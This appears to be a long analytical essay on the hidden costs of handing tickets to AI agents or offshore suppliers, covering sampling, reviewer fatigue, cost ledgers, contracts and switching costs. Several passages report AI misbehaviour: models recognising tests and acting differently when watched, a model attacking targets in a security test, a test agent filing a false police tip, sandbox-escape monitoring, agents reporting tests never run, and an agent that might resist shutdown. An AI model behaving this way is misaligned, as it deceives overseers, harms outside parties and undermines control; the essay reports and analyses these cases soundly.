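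The client may learn little about a new version of an agent from the previous version's results. If the client checks 10 tickets a week, it needs about six weeks to check 59. If the vendor changes the model every two months, the client has only two or three weeks to use what it has learned before starting again. It can reach 59 sooner by checking more tickets immediately after a change.

A model's quality can also fall without a new version. In September 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a bug had lowered the quality of some answers from Claude Haiku 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 between 26 August and 5 September. The company said it never intentionally degrades quality because of demand (quoted in Willison, 2025). A client that inspected a sample in early August and then stopped would have missed the problem, so clients should check a few tickets every week even when nothing appears to have changed.

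### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Anthropic put Claude Haiku 4.5 in invented situations designed to tempt it into blackmail, attempted murder or framing someone for a financial crime. The model often wrote that it thought it was in a test. According to the company's report, which Willison quotes, Anthropic did not trust the results to show how the model would act in similar real situations, and chose not to publish them in full.

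These situations were much stranger than a broken invoice, so they are weak evidence that an agent will recognise an ordinary test ticket. A model also does not always act differently when it realises that a situation is real. Anthropic edited the record of one security incident to give Claude Mythos 5 stronger signs that its targets were real. The model still attacked, although it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm.

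Inspecting a random sample of finished tickets largely avoids the problem. The client chooses the sample after the agent has done the work, so the agent can't tell which tickets the client will inspect. Prepared test tickets are still useful because the client knows the right answers, but an agent that does much better on them than on ordinary work may have recognised them.

### Reviewers who pay less attention

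Human reviewers may become less careful as agents produce more work. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' code changes. As reviewers gained experience with agents' changes, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Changes also waited about 3.5 times as long for a review. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same period.

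The paper interprets this as habituation, with approval becoming a reflex as the workload grows. It rules out smaller changes as the cause because the median size of a change stayed flat. But changes of the same size may have become easier to review, either because the agents improved or because reviewers learned which tasks to give them. The study is therefore better evidence that scrutiny fell than that reviewers missed more faults.

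*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar decline in open-source projects for AI research. By the end of the period it covered, at least 17% of changes showed traces of AI use, and people were writing fewer comments per thousand lines. The share of changes reviewed by a second person was typically about 8 percentage points lower for AI-assisted changes than for others. This gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive contributors may account for it.

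Reviewers describe the work as tiring. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), most survey respondents said AI had increased the number of changes they received, and 25.9% called low-effort AI submissions from newcomers a major problem. Developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reported that heavier reviewing interfered with their other duties, although the study's evidence on whether more changes were escaping review was inconclusive. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), which analyses practitioners' public comments, attributes part of the strain to reviewers often having to work out why the code exists before judging whether it is right. People annoyed by reviewing may be more likely to comment, so these opinions cannot show how common the problem is.

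A client that inspects more tickets by asking reviewers to work faster may not catch more skipped work. If it raises its inspection rate from 10% to 20%, but reviewers then notice a quarter of the skipped work in the tickets they inspect instead of half, the supplier's chance of getting caught is still 5%. The client can check whether reviewers are missing more by planting a few known faults in the queue every month and recording how many they find.

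### Why a rational reviewer might stop checking

Fatigue is not the only possible cause. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI and check the result, or give it to an AI without checking. The worker weighs the chance of success against the effort, and the model assumes no tiredness or misplaced trust. If the worker delegates the task and checks it with effort s, the chance of success is

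p_a + (1 − p_a) × φ(s) × p_w.

Here p_a is the AI's success rate, p_w is the worker's, and φ(s) is the chance that the worker notices an error. Checking can help only when the AI has failed, so a better AI gives the worker less reason to check.

The switch from careful work to unchecked work can be sudden. In one of their numerical examples, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Success is worth 8 units to the worker and failure takes away 6, so the 10-point drop in the success rate lowers the worker's expected payoff by 1.4 units. If a worker is so poor at spotting AI errors that checking isn't worth the effort, they will still do the task by hand when it takes 1.3 units of effort. When it takes 1.5, they give the AI every task and check none of its work.

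The employer loses from this. It gains 14 units from a success and loses 12 from a failure, so the lower success rate reduces its payoff by 2.6 units per task. It saves only 0.45 units, because it bears 30% of the cost of the worker's effort. A client's own staff can therefore make sensible choices that lose it the benefit of inspection. The client can give staff a stronger reason to find faults, or train them to spot faults with less effort, but Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi warn that some such changes can backfire. In their model, better checking skills sometimes lead a worker to delegate too much.

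### Reviews by AI

An AI reviewer can examine every ticket, so it can be useful even if it is worse at spotting faults than a person. Suppose 50 of 1,000 tickets are faulty, and an AI reviewer flags 40% of the faulty ones and 5% of the sound ones. A person then has 68 flagged tickets to check, of which 20 are faulty and about 48 are sound. Checking 100 tickets at random would take more work and include only about 5 faulty ones. The client should also have a person check a random sample of the unflagged tickets, since 30 faulty tickets were not flagged.

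Evidence on how much AI reviewers miss is harder to find than evidence on what they catch. In OpenAI's examination of programming tests, described earlier, the AI-assisted review identified less than half as many overly lenient tests as the engineers did. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company ran automated monitors over recent internal tests of unreleased models. The monitors found several errors in how staff had set up the isolated test environments, some of which models had used. The monitors found no case of a model breaking out of a properly used environment to reach forbidden outside systems. These results show that automated review can find real problems, but without planted faults or a human check of the same records, they don't show how many it missed.

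### A false tip to the police

A complete record is useful only if somebody reads it in time. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was taking a test that required it to invent and carry out tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The model filled in and submitted the site's form, indicating that it might have information about a case.

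According to Fortune, the police learned of this only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. The police found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that the site had never forwarded it to them. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) cites a TechCrunch report that Anthropic itself took more than two months to discover the tip.

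Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form among four kinds of unintended action and describes the effects of the known cases as minimal. The spam label helped in this case, but a similar delay could be expensive for a client. If an agent sends three wrong $60 refunds a day, the client loses $14,580 in 81 days. Reading the log every week would limit the loss to about $1,260.

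Some actions need a check before they happen. Anthropic has built a classifier, a program that sorts actions into categories, to detect when a model aggressively probes a test environment, tries to escape from one or unexpectedly gains internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This is close to the real-time monitoring Liu studied, except that a program does most of it. But a classifier that looks only for those events might well have allowed the police tip, because the test required the model to use real websites. A client needs its own list of actions that require approval. For the firm with the invoicing program, the list would include refunds above a set amount, messages to all customers and changes to stored names.

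## Adding up the full cost of a delegated ticket

Inspection is one of several costs that the supplier's price leaves out. To decide whether delegating a ticket saves money, a client has to compare the cost of doing it in-house with the sum of six items:

- the supplier's price
- specification, which is the time employees spend writing the ticket and explaining the work
- coordination, such as meetings and answers to the supplier's questions
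- review of the finished work
- rework on the faults that the review finds
- losses from escaped defects, which the review misses

The supplier's invoice covers only the supplier's price. The client's own employees spend time on specification, coordination, review and much of the rework, and many firms don't record that time by ticket. The cost of escaped defects is even harder to see, because it appears months later as a refund, a repair or a lost customer. These defects account for most of what quality shading costs the client.

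### One ticket, two suppliers

Suppose a ticket costs a firm $400 to do in-house, including a colleague's review and the cost of the usual mistakes. The firm's employees cost $60 an hour, or $1 a minute. An offshore supplier offers to do the ticket for $150. An employee would spend 60 minutes specifying the work and answering questions, and 70 minutes reviewing the result.

Suppose also that one result in eight is faulty. The review catches four-fifths of the faulty ones, and an employee redoes those for $400 each. The rest go undetected and cost the firm $2,000 each. In 1,000 tickets, 125 would be faulty. The firm would catch 100 of them and pay $40,000 to redo them, or $40 per ticket across all 1,000. The other 25 would cost it $50,000, or $50 per ticket.

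An AI agent does the same ticket for $5. If nothing else changes, the costs are:

| | Offshore supplier | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $150 | $5 |
| Specification and coordination | $60 | $60 |
| Review | $70 | $70 |
| Expected rework | $40 | $40 |
| Expected escaped defects | $50 | $50 |
| Total | $370 | $225 |
| Saving compared with in-house work | $30 | $175 |

Going offshore saves the firm only $30, although the supplier's price is $250 below the in-house cost. The agent's price is 97% lower than the supplier's, but the total cost is only 39% lower. With the agent, the firm's own labour on specification, review and rework comes to $170, about three-quarters of the total. Cutting ten minutes from the review without missing more faults would save $10, twice as much as getting the agent for free.

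The agent's work may of course be better or worse than the supplier's, or take more or less time to review. This table shows the total cost under other assumptions:

| What changes | Offshore supplier | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $370 | $225 |
| Review takes 100 minutes | $400 | $255 |
| Review takes 245 minutes | $545 | $400 |
| One result in six is faulty | $400 | $255 |
| One result in four is faulty | $460 | $315 |
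| About 37% of results are faulty | $545 | $400 |
| Review takes 140 minutes and one result in four is faulty | $530 | $385 |
| Review takes 35 minutes and catches only half of the faulty results | $395 | $250 |
| Nobody reviews the work | $460 | $315 |

Half an hour of extra review cancels the saving from offshoring. Using the agent still saves money until review takes three and a half times as long or the share of faulty results almost triples.

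If the firm stopped reviewing the agent's work, it would be $90 worse off per ticket. It would save $110 on review and rework, but the expected loss from escaped defects would rise from $50 to $250. A manager who looked only at invoices and timesheets would think the change had worked, because those records would show the saving but not the added loss.

### A pilot project that went 83% over budget

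Krekling (2018), in *Outsourcing av kjernekompetanse*, followed a Norwegian company he calls EpimethIT. It couldn't hire enough developers locally, so in a pilot project in the autumn of 2017 it gave a job of medium complexity to a supplier that offered a team based in the EU. Unlike the German company Dibbern and colleagues studied, EpimethIT recorded the hours its employees spent on the outsourced work.

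| | Planned | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Client's hours | 360 | 806 |
| Supplier's hours on project coordination | 90 | 283 |
| Supplier's hours on development and testing | 300 | 1,126 |
| Total cost, including the client's staff time (Norwegian kroner) | 1.44 million | 2.64 million |

In planning for the extra costs, EpimethIT expected its own staff to do 48% of the hours, set money aside for travel and equipment, and added 10% for surprises. It still spent 83% more than planned. Even then it needed more hours to finish the job, because its security rules kept the supplier out of some systems.

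The client's 806 hours included 189 of management, 161 from product specialists and 153 of development. Staff guessed that they could have done the job themselves in 150 to 200 hours. If they were right, EpimethIT's developers spent about as long on the delegated job as they would have needed to write the software themselves. The guess was probably too low, since the job grew along the way. EpimethIT could not check it against a similar project because it did not normally record hours.

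Several things increased the hours. The client gave the supplier's team only three days of introduction. The client worked without fixed deadlines and finished things when they were ready, but the supplier was used to two-week cycles and its project manager pushed for fast delivery. Quality fell after the client changed the requirements partway through. EpimethIT's technical lead met the supplier's team every day and complained that he got very little of his own work done. EpimethIT valued his time at 850 kroner an hour, so the accounts understate this loss if his own work was worth more than that.

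This was one short project, so the costs of starting up made up a large share of the total. Participants thought the supplier's team became much more effective over the three months, and they expected to estimate a similar job better next time. EpimethIT ended the relationship but considered the pilot worth the money, because it had learned what to look for in its next supplier. Krekling did not interview the supplier, which might have blamed the client for more of the overrun.

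### How far other firms miss

Most firms seem to misjudge their costs by less. *Uncovering the hidden costs of offshoring* (Larsen, Manning and Pedersen, 2013) examined 531 projects at 183 American and European firms, comparing the expected saving on each project, as a percentage of total costs, with the saving achieved. On average, the firms fell short by 6.7 percentage points. The saving matched the expectation in 52% of the projects, fell short by up to 10 points in 27%, and fell short by more in 21%.

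The average somewhat overstates the bias, because the researchers dropped the few projects that saved more than expected. But the 52% may overstate how many projects went to plan. The firms reported their own savings, and a firm that never counts its employees' hours can easily miss a shortfall.

The shortfall averaged 7.9 points when firms outsourced the work and 5.3 when they moved it to their own foreign offices. Both kinds of project achieved similar savings, but firms had expected more from outsourcing. On the $400 ticket, 7.9 points is about $32, enough to turn the $30 offshore saving into a small loss.

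Among outsourced projects, firms' estimates were further off for the kinds of task that suppliers rated as complex. The number of years since a firm's first offshoring project had no clear effect by itself. It did seem to reduce the extra error on complex outsourced tasks, but this result is only weakly significant. Firms that wanted to redesign their processes as part of the move also coped better with complex tasks.

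In *The influence of task- and location-specific complexity*, Handley and Benton (2013) used data from both sides of 102 outsourcing relationships to study how control and coordination costs grow. Both were higher when the service was larger or the supplier was farther away. Only control costs were significantly higher when the service covered a broader range of tasks or more dispersed locations. A client that adds refunds and database faults to a contract for password resets should therefore allow for more checking, even if the work needs no more coordination.

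Some of their results are odd enough to discourage using them as a formula. Customised services had lower control costs, and both kinds of cost were lower when the supplier's culture was more distant from the client's. Clients may give culturally distant suppliers work that is easier to manage, but this is a guess.

Underestimating costs may also harm the work itself. *Failing to Estimate the Costs of Offshoring* (Larsen, 2016) found, in a survey of Danish and Swedish firms, that activities whose costs had been underestimated performed worse after the move. Larsen argues that managers divert attention and money from the work to deal with the unexpected costs. The link was weaker when the activity had clear boundaries and stronger when it depended on constant communication. Causation could also run the other way, since work that goes badly tends to cost more than planned. Still, it is easy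 to imagine a firm that budgeted 20 minutes to review the $225 ticket being tempted to cut the review short when it needs 70.

### When employees' time becomes the limit

Suppose five employees work 40 hours a week on tickets, and the whole $400 in-house cost is their time. Without the agent, they finish 30 tickets a week. With it, each ticket takes an average of 170 minutes of their time for specification, review and rework, so they can finish about 70. A faster agent wouldn't raise this number. If the firm starts 80 tickets a week anyway, the backlog grows by about ten a week. After ten weeks, about 100 tickets are waiting, and a new one waits more than a week, even though each review still takes 70 minutes.

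According to Gergely in *The Pulse*, engineering directors started talking in early 2026 about the bottleneck moving from writing code to reviewing it, as Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.4 began to write more and better code at most companies.

The broadest measurements come from the company Faros AI, which analysed two years of records from 22,000 developers. It compared the period when each organisation used AI least with the period when it used AI most, according to a post by the software vendor Hyrax (2026). A later Hyrax summary (2026) reports that developers completed 34% more tasks when AI use was highest, but the median time a change spent in review rose by 441% and bugs per developer rose by 54%. Other things may also have changed between the two periods.

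A 441% rise means that reviews took 5.4 times as long. That time includes waiting, which can grow while the labour per ticket stays the same, as in the example of the five employees. The rise is therefore good evidence of queues but poor evidence of what a review costs. If the extra time were all labour, reviewing the agent's ticket would cost $379 instead of $70, and the total of $534 would be well above the in-house cost.

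Developers also completed more tasks, so bugs per task rose less than the number of bugs did, by about 15% if both figures are per developer. An increase of that size would raise the agent's rate of faulty results from one in eight to one in seven, and the total cost of the ticket from $225 to about $238.

Some of the Faros figures are hard to reconcile. Incidents per code change rose by 243%, while monthly incidents rose by only 58%. If both figures describe the same firms, the number of code changes must have fallen by more than half, even though the number of tasks rose by 34%. The averages may cover different sets of firms. The direction of these results is more trustworthy than their size, especially since the vendors that published them have tools to sell.

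Larridin, also a vendor, cites LinearB data in which projects accepted 32.7% of AI-generated changes within 30 days, compared with 84.4% of changes people wrote by hand. If the firm accepted only 32.7% of the agent's results and an employee redid every rejected ticket for $400, the total would be about $454 per ticket, and the firm would lose money by using the agent. If the firm instead sent rejected tickets back to the agent and reviewed each new attempt in full, it would need about three attempts per ticket, for a total of about $339, assuming every attempt has the same chance of success. LinearB's figure also doesn't show why the other changes weren't merged, and developers may have discarded some that were experiments and took little effort.

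In public projects, by contrast, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' changes took less time to merge than people's in every quarter it covered, although the overall difference was negligible. The agents' changes were also smaller on average. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* also found that agents' changes had a lower median time to merge in every month.

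However, a quick merge can mean that nobody reviewed the change. Among projects that merged some changes without review, *3100 Opinions* found that 69% of agents' changes to tests went unreviewed, as did 41% of their changes that reorganised code and 25% of their bug fixes. For people's changes, the rate was between 8% and 14% for every type of change. These projects spent less effort on review, but time to merge doesn't show whether they later had to fix defects that review would have caught.

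The evidence therefore supports the idea that review has become a bottleneck, at least inside companies, but it does not show that review has cancelled out the gain from AI. Developers in the Faros data still finished a third more tasks, though that figure doesn't account for the additional bugs and incidents.

Customer support has a different balance of costs. Each ticket is small and the client cannot afford to review them all, so the client's own labour costs little and the saving depends almost entirely on the wrong answers that nobody checks. Suppose an employee who costs $30 an hour spends 12 minutes on a conversation, or $6. An AI agent resolves it for $0.99, and the client checks one conversation in 20 at $3 per check, which averages $0.15 per conversation. The saving is $4.86. If a wrong answer costs the client an average of $40, the saving disappears once the agent gives wrong answers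 about 12 percentage points more often than employees do.

### Finding faults faster than staff can fix them

EpimethIT had little trouble finding faults. Its ticket system held 92 entries for the pilot, including 40 for faults and 21 for work that the client had not specified well enough. These counts are rough because the supplier's staff did not always file tickets correctly. According to Krekling, the technical lead eventually gave up reviewing the code because there were too many faults and he kept seeing the same ones.

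A cheap AI reviewer could make this problem worse. In the earlier example, the reviewer flagged 68 of 1,000 tickets, of which 20 were really faulty. If an employee needs an hour to check each flagged ticket and 400 minutes to redo each faulty one, the work takes about 201 hours. If the firm closes 1,000 tickets a month and has one employee with 160 hours for this work, the backlog grows by about 41 hours every month. A second AI reviewer would lengthen the list of suspected faults without adding time for repairs, and customers lose just as much from an unrepaired fault whether or not the firm has found it.

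The firm could hand the repairs to the agent too. At 130 minutes each for specification and review, the 20 repairs would take employees about 43 hours instead of 133. The whole job would then fit into the month, even after an employee redid the two or three repairs the agent got wrong. This works only for faults the agent can repair. An agent that made a mistake because it didn't know a business rule will probably make it again unless somebody tells it the rule.

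### How the client's costs could fall

The ledger treats 70 minutes of review as fixed, but AI is already taking over some of that work. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites GitHub's report that its Copilot reviewer has carried out more than 60 million reviews, a tenfold increase in less than a year. An agent now takes part in more than one in five reviews on GitHub, though it may not have replaced a person in all of them.

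Suppose an AI reviewer examines every ticket for $5 and an employee reads only one ticket in four. Review costs $22.50 instead of $70. If the AI and the employee together still catch 70% of faulty results, rework costs $35, escaped defects cost $75 and the total falls from $225 to about $198. The change saves money as long as they catch at least 56%. Given the doubts about AI reviewers, a client would have to measure the catch rate with planted faults before relying on it. Escaped defects would also become the largest cost, so looking for them after tickets close would matter more.

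Osmani also points out that changes that could do more damage need more review. If an escaped fault costs $100 instead of $2,000, leaving the agent's work unreviewed costs an average of $12.50 a ticket, so a $70 review costs more than it saves. This may be why some projects skip review more often for agents' tests than for agents' bug fixes. But those projects may underestimate the harm a bad test can do, since it can let many later faults through.

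Clients can learn to spend less on specification and coordination too, though it may take years. *What's the True Hourly Cost of Offshoring?*, Smite and Van Solingen's study of a Dutch software company and its Indian vendor, warns that comparing wages alone could suggest savings of up to 90%, because it leaves out travel, staff turnover, miscommunication and knowledge transfer. Krekling cites another study by Smite and colleagues as finding that offshore projects often run into problems before they improve, and can take two to four years to save money.

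A firm that uses an AI agent can keep some of what it learns in an instruction file. If the file halves the time needed to specify a ticket, the firm saves $30 on every ticket, six times what it pays for the agent. What the firm knows about the agent's typical mistakes may no longer apply after a change of model, but records of its own costs stay useful for longer. If employees note how many minutes they spend specifying, reviewing and redoing each ticket, the firm can recalculate the full cost whenever the agent or its price changes.

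## Holding the supplier to account and keeping the ability to leave

By the time a client discovers an escaped defect, it has usually paid for the ticket. It can still ask the supplier to redo the work under a warranty, deduct a penalty set in the contract, or bring a legal claim. It can also warn other firms, which damages the supplier's reputation, and give its next contract to another supplier. A supplier that expects any of this has a reason to work carefully from the start.

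### When courts make mistakes

*Outsourcing, Product Quality, and Contract Enforcement* (Lu, Ng and Tao, 2011) models how much a legal claim can achieve. A firm needs a component, which it can make itself or buy. Whoever makes it chooses a level of care *x*, which costs c(x) and equals the probability that the component is good. A bad component costs the firm α. If the firm makes the component itself, it adds care until the cost of a little more equals the loss it would prevent, so c′(x) = α.

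An outside supplier doesn't suffer this loss and pays for it only if a court would make it pay. The court decides correctly with probability θ, which is more than a half. Knowing this, the two sides settle for what they expect the court to award. The supplier pays θα for a bad component and (1 − θ)α for a good one, because the buyer can complain about good work too. Care saves the supplier only the difference between these payments, so it stops at

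c′(x) = (2θ − 1)α.

Suppose an escaped defect costs the client $2,000 and courts are right 80% of the time. The supplier expects to pay $1,600 for a faulty ticket and $400 for a sound one, so careful work saves it $1,200. If courts were right 60% of the time, careful work would save it $400. If they were always right, it would save the full $2,000, and an outside supplier would be as careful as the firm itself. But the model assumes both sides can see the quality, and a client that never notices a missing test won't make a claim, however good the courts are.

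Lu and colleagues tested the theory on a World Bank survey of 2,400 firms in 18 Chinese cities in 2003. They compared the share of parts each firm bought from outside with the share of its products or services that carried a quality guarantee. The guaranteed share averaged 89%. Firms that outsourced one standard deviation more (39 percentage points) had a guaranteed share 3.8 points lower. The difference shrank to 1.7 points after adjusting for industry, city, and characteristics of the firm and its chief executive. A third estimate, meant to remove any remaining bias, put the difference at 12.7 points, or 14.2% of the average guaranteed share.

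The third estimate predicts each firm's outsourcing from that of firms in the same industry in other cities. But once the researchers adjust for the industry's average, a low figure in other cities mostly reflects a high figure in the firm's own city. A local cluster of cheap, low-quality firms that outsource heavily could therefore still distort the result. All three estimates have the same sign, but the largest is about seven times the smallest.

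The survey also asked managers how likely the legal system was to uphold their contract and property rights in a dispute. The average answer ranged from 42% in Wenzhou to 86% in Chongqing. In the simpler of the paper's two estimates, the same increase in outsourcing was associated with a 3.1-point fall in guarantees for a firm with Wenzhou's average confidence in the law, but only a 0.2-point fall for one with Chongqing's. This fits the theory, although managers who trust the courts may also differ in other ways.

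A guarantee is only a proxy for quality, because whether a firm offers one also depends on the cost of repairs. Suppose a breakdown does $100 of harm to a customer, and good products break 2% of the time and bad ones 6%. In the model, a guarantee can distinguish good products from bad ones only if a repair costs the maker between $100 and $300. If repairs are much cheaper, makers of bad products offer guarantees too, and if they are much more expensive, nobody does. Guarantees could also become rarer without any fall in quality, because a firm that can't recover the cost of a bad part from its supplier has less reason to promise its customers free repairs.

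Clients should be equally careful about an AI vendor's offer to redo failed tickets for free. Another attempt costs the vendor a few dollars of computing, so a bad vendor can afford the promise almost as easily as a good one. An offer to pay for the damage that failed tickets cause would be better evidence of the quality of the vendor's work.

### Reputation and the next contract

Banerjee and Duflo (2000), in *Reputation Effects and the Limits of Contracting*, studied 230 custom software projects by 125 Indian companies. Nobody knows how difficult such a project is until the work begins, and when it runs over budget each side can blame the other. Olken (2008), in *Firms and Contracts Lecture 1*, explains how reputation might help. A fixed price makes the supplier pay for overruns, but it also lets the client exploit the supplier, for instance by demanding extra work. Payment by time and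 materials removes that risk for the supplier, but a client will agree to it only with a supplier it trusts. If reputation matters, time and materials contracts should therefore be more common for older suppliers, repeat clients, and work that a supplier does for its own parent company.

Banerjee and Duflo classed each contract as fixed-price, mixed, or time and materials, and adjusted for project and client characteristics. They also examined who paid for overruns. Both the original contracts and the results of later renegotiation varied with supplier characteristics plausibly linked to reputation. Shi and Susarla (2009), in *Choosing Procurement Contracts To Facilitate Self-Enforcement*, summarise the finding as evidence that suppliers known for sharing the cost of overruns are more likely to get contracts that reimburse their costs.

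The study gives evidence that a good reputation earns a supplier better terms, but weaker evidence that it leads to better work. A client sees an overrun on the bill but may never notice a missing test. Older suppliers may also get different contracts because they have more skill or take different projects, and adjustments are unlikely to account for all of these differences.

Reputations can also be specific. In Shi and Susarla's data on American IT outsourcing contracts, suppliers with a reputation for bargaining fairly over changes were more likely to get fixed-price contracts, while those with a reputation for cutting costs were more likely to get contracts that reimbursed their costs. A client that calls a supplier's former customers should therefore ask about the specific problem it fears, such as how many faults appeared after the warranty ended. If it asks only whether they were satisfied,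 it will mostly learn how the supplier did on what those customers could see.

Reputation works only if news of bad work reaches the next buyer. Olken describes a model by Jean Tirole in which a buyer discovers a seller's past bad work only some of the time. Sellers who would otherwise cheat protect their records if discovery is likely enough, but when it is unlikely they cheat, and buyers learn to expect it. An industry can then keep a bad reputation because honest newcomers have no way to distinguish themselves.

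AI vendors are more exposed to scrutiny than most suppliers because thousands of clients may use the same model. When one client reports a fault, others can check for it, and a general decline in quality, like Claude Code's, soon becomes public. But few firms publish their ticket records, so if an agent keeps breaking a rule that only one firm's accountant cares about, no other client will hear of it.

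The threat of losing the next contract can deter a supplier even if other firms never hear about its bad work, but only if there is likely to be a next contract. Suppose a supplier handles 100 tickets a month and makes $100 on each if it works carefully or $180 if it skips the hidden work. Each month there is also a 5% chance that the contract ends for unrelated reasons. Careful work is then worth $10,000 a month for an average of 20 months, or $200,000. Skipping the hidden work brings in $18,000 a month until the contract ends or the client finds out and leaves. Careful work becomes more profitable once the client has about a 4% chance of finding out each month. If the contract is winding down and has a 50% chance of ending each month, the client's chance of finding out would have to be 80%. The client should therefore inspect more closely as a contract nears its end.

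### What a client can claim from an AI vendor

Standard terms give a client few grounds for a claim. Under its *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic provides its services and their outputs "as is" and doesn't promise that outputs are accurate or complete. The client has to judge whether an output suits its purpose and whether a person should review it, and the terms contain no penalty for bad work.

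A client that still has a claim must first try to settle it informally for 45 days. After that it goes to arbitration, in Dublin for European clients and in San Francisco for everybody else. Each side's liability is capped at the fees the client paid in the previous 12 months, and excludes lost profits, lost data and savings the client had expected. These limits apply to negligence too, as far as the law allows, but not to Anthropic's promise to defend clients against claims that their paid use of the service infringes intellectual property. That promise doesn't cover mistakes such as an agent refunding the wrong customer.

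A liability cap tied to fees falls with the price. Suppose the firm in the earlier cost example gives an agent 1,000 tickets a month at $5 each. It pays $60,000 a year and could recover at most that amount. Escaped defects cost it an average of $50 a ticket, or $600,000 a year, and the terms would exclude part of that loss. The same clause in a contract with the offshore supplier, which charges $150 a ticket, would allow claims of up to $1.8 million. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit liability for experimental features to $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever is less, so a client would be unwise to let an experimental feature issue refunds.

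Anthropic gives 30 days' notice of new prices and of most changes to its terms. The clauses on warranties, fees and termination contain no promise to keep a model unchanged or to announce changes to it. Such a change may matter more than a new price to a client that relies on earlier samples of an agent's work.

These are one vendor's standard terms, and the two sides can amend them in a signed document. A large client could ask for notice of model changes, a month's overlap with the old version, and a credit for each faulty ticket. Companies that build products on another developer's model can also offer more than the developer does. For example, Intercom doesn't charge for a conversation that ends with a request for more help. But if such a company buys its model on terms like Anthropic's, it can recover little of a large claim from the developer, so it has reason to limit what it promises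 its own clients.

The client may also be liable to its own customers. Kolt notes that under American agency law, a principal is liable for harm caused by its own negligence in selecting, training or supervising an agent. He suggests a comparable rule for those who design, deploy and supervise AI agents. When several companies are involved, he would divide liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. A vendor might then be liable for a model that habitually reports tests it never ran, and a client for letting an agent issue refunds without a limit. A client could then have to compensate its customers in full and recover very little from the vendor.

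### Whether pressure on the vendor reaches the model

Kolt doubts that the usual remedies can work on an AI agent directly. Fines, prison and disgrace deter people, but AI agents do not by default value money, freedom or a good name. Developers could try to make agents value these things, but Kolt expects that to backfire. Besides the conflicts of interest mentioned earlier, an agent that valued its own freedom might resist being shut down. The client can end the relationship instead, but this may be very expensive if the agent does work the business can't do without.

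He also doubts that monitoring will work well. Agents can work too fast and on too large a scale for people to follow. Other AI agents could watch them, but these monitors may have the same weaknesses, and people who trust them may pay less attention. Monitoring also only finds problems, and somebody still has to act on them.

The main reply is that remedies can work on the vendor. Kolt cites Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira, who argue that AI companies may be highly sensitive to reputational damage and could train their agents to take it into account. Clients would complain or leave, the vendor would lose money, and its engineers would change the training so that the next model behaves differently.

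Any of these steps can fail. Anthropic's terms forbid it to train models on a client's content. This protects confidential tickets, but it also means a fault that appears in them won't affect training unless the client reports it. A client that spends $60,000 a year is unlikely to change a large developer's priorities by itself. A new model may also arrive months after the fault caused harm.

Pressure from clients can also lead a vendor to train its model for the wrong things. Clients complain about what they notice, such as failed tests and slow answers, so a vendor that trains its model to reduce complaints may improve the visible parts of the work and neglect the rest. Holmstrom and Milgrom described the same problem in human workers. The client can counter this a little by reporting the hidden faults its inspections find, with the logs as proof.

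Kolt's objection therefore seems right about penalties aimed at the agent, and the reply seems right about the vendor. But the process the reply describes is slow and depends on many clients. A client with a bad agent needs a remedy it can use right away and on its own, and the most dependable one is to give the work to somebody else.

### What makes leaving expensive

A client that would find it hard to leave its supplier pays more even if it stays. Shi and Susarla model a client that needs a change to a system its supplier has built. The client and supplier settle on a price halfway between what the change would cost the supplier and what it would cost a rival. If it would cost the supplier $10,000 and a rival $14,000, the client pays $12,000. If the supplier has made the system so confusing that a rival would need $24,000, the client pays $17,000 for the same change. The supplier can make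 the system harder for rivals to change by writing opaque code, using its own proprietary technology, or being slow to share what it knows.

Clients can also lose the ability to do the work themselves. *Vendor*, a software practitioner's opinion column in Communications of the ACM, argues that a firm that outsources its routine programming removes the junior jobs in which its future experts would have learned the business. It also warns against letting suppliers take over cost estimates and progress reports, because the client then sees only what the supplier wants it to see. The column describes a consulting company that held meetings to decide how inefficiently it should work to earn the most from a project. One person's experiences can't show how common such conduct is. The point about skills is still plausible, because in the FRONTEND project only a few of the client's employees understood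 its old system, and the supplier couldn't do the work without them.

Switching from one AI agent to another should usually be easier than replacing a human supplier. The new agent can read the code and instruction files immediately, and under Anthropic's terms the client owns the outputs and can leave at any time by giving notice. The client can make switching easier still by keeping its instructions, stored corrections and test tickets in plain files on its own systems, rather than in a format only one vendor's product can read.

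Returning the work to employees may be much harder. A human supplier might make a system hard to understand on purpose, but an agent can have the same effect by writing more code than anyone at the firm reads. After two years, the firm may own a program that none of its staff can repair. The firm may also lose the service without choosing to leave. Anthropic can end the agreement with 30 days' notice, or immediately if it reasonably believes the law forbids it to provide the service. It can also suspend access if it believes the firm has broken its usage rules.

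A company's announcement that it has moved customer service back from AI to people is evidence that its plans changed, but it is little evidence of why they changed or of these costs. The company may have reopened one phone line or rebuilt a whole department, and it may have hired staff because it had more customers. A client looking for lessons should find out how many conversations moved, how long the move took, and whether complaints and repeat contacts fell afterwards.

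### Staying able to leave

Keeping some tickets in-house preserves the firm's skills and gives it an up-to-date baseline. At $400 a ticket in-house and $225 with the agent, keeping 20 tickets a month costs the firm an extra $3,500 and takes about 133 hours, most of one employee's time. Suppose having this employee would save the firm $300,000 in recruitment, training and delays if it had to take the work back. Keeping the 20 tickets then pays for itself if the chance of having to take the work back is at least 1.2% a month, or about 13% a year. For 50 tickets, the chance would have to be about 3% a month, which is hard to justify as insurance alone. The firm should choose most of the 20 at random, to give a fair baseline, and rotate the employees who do them.

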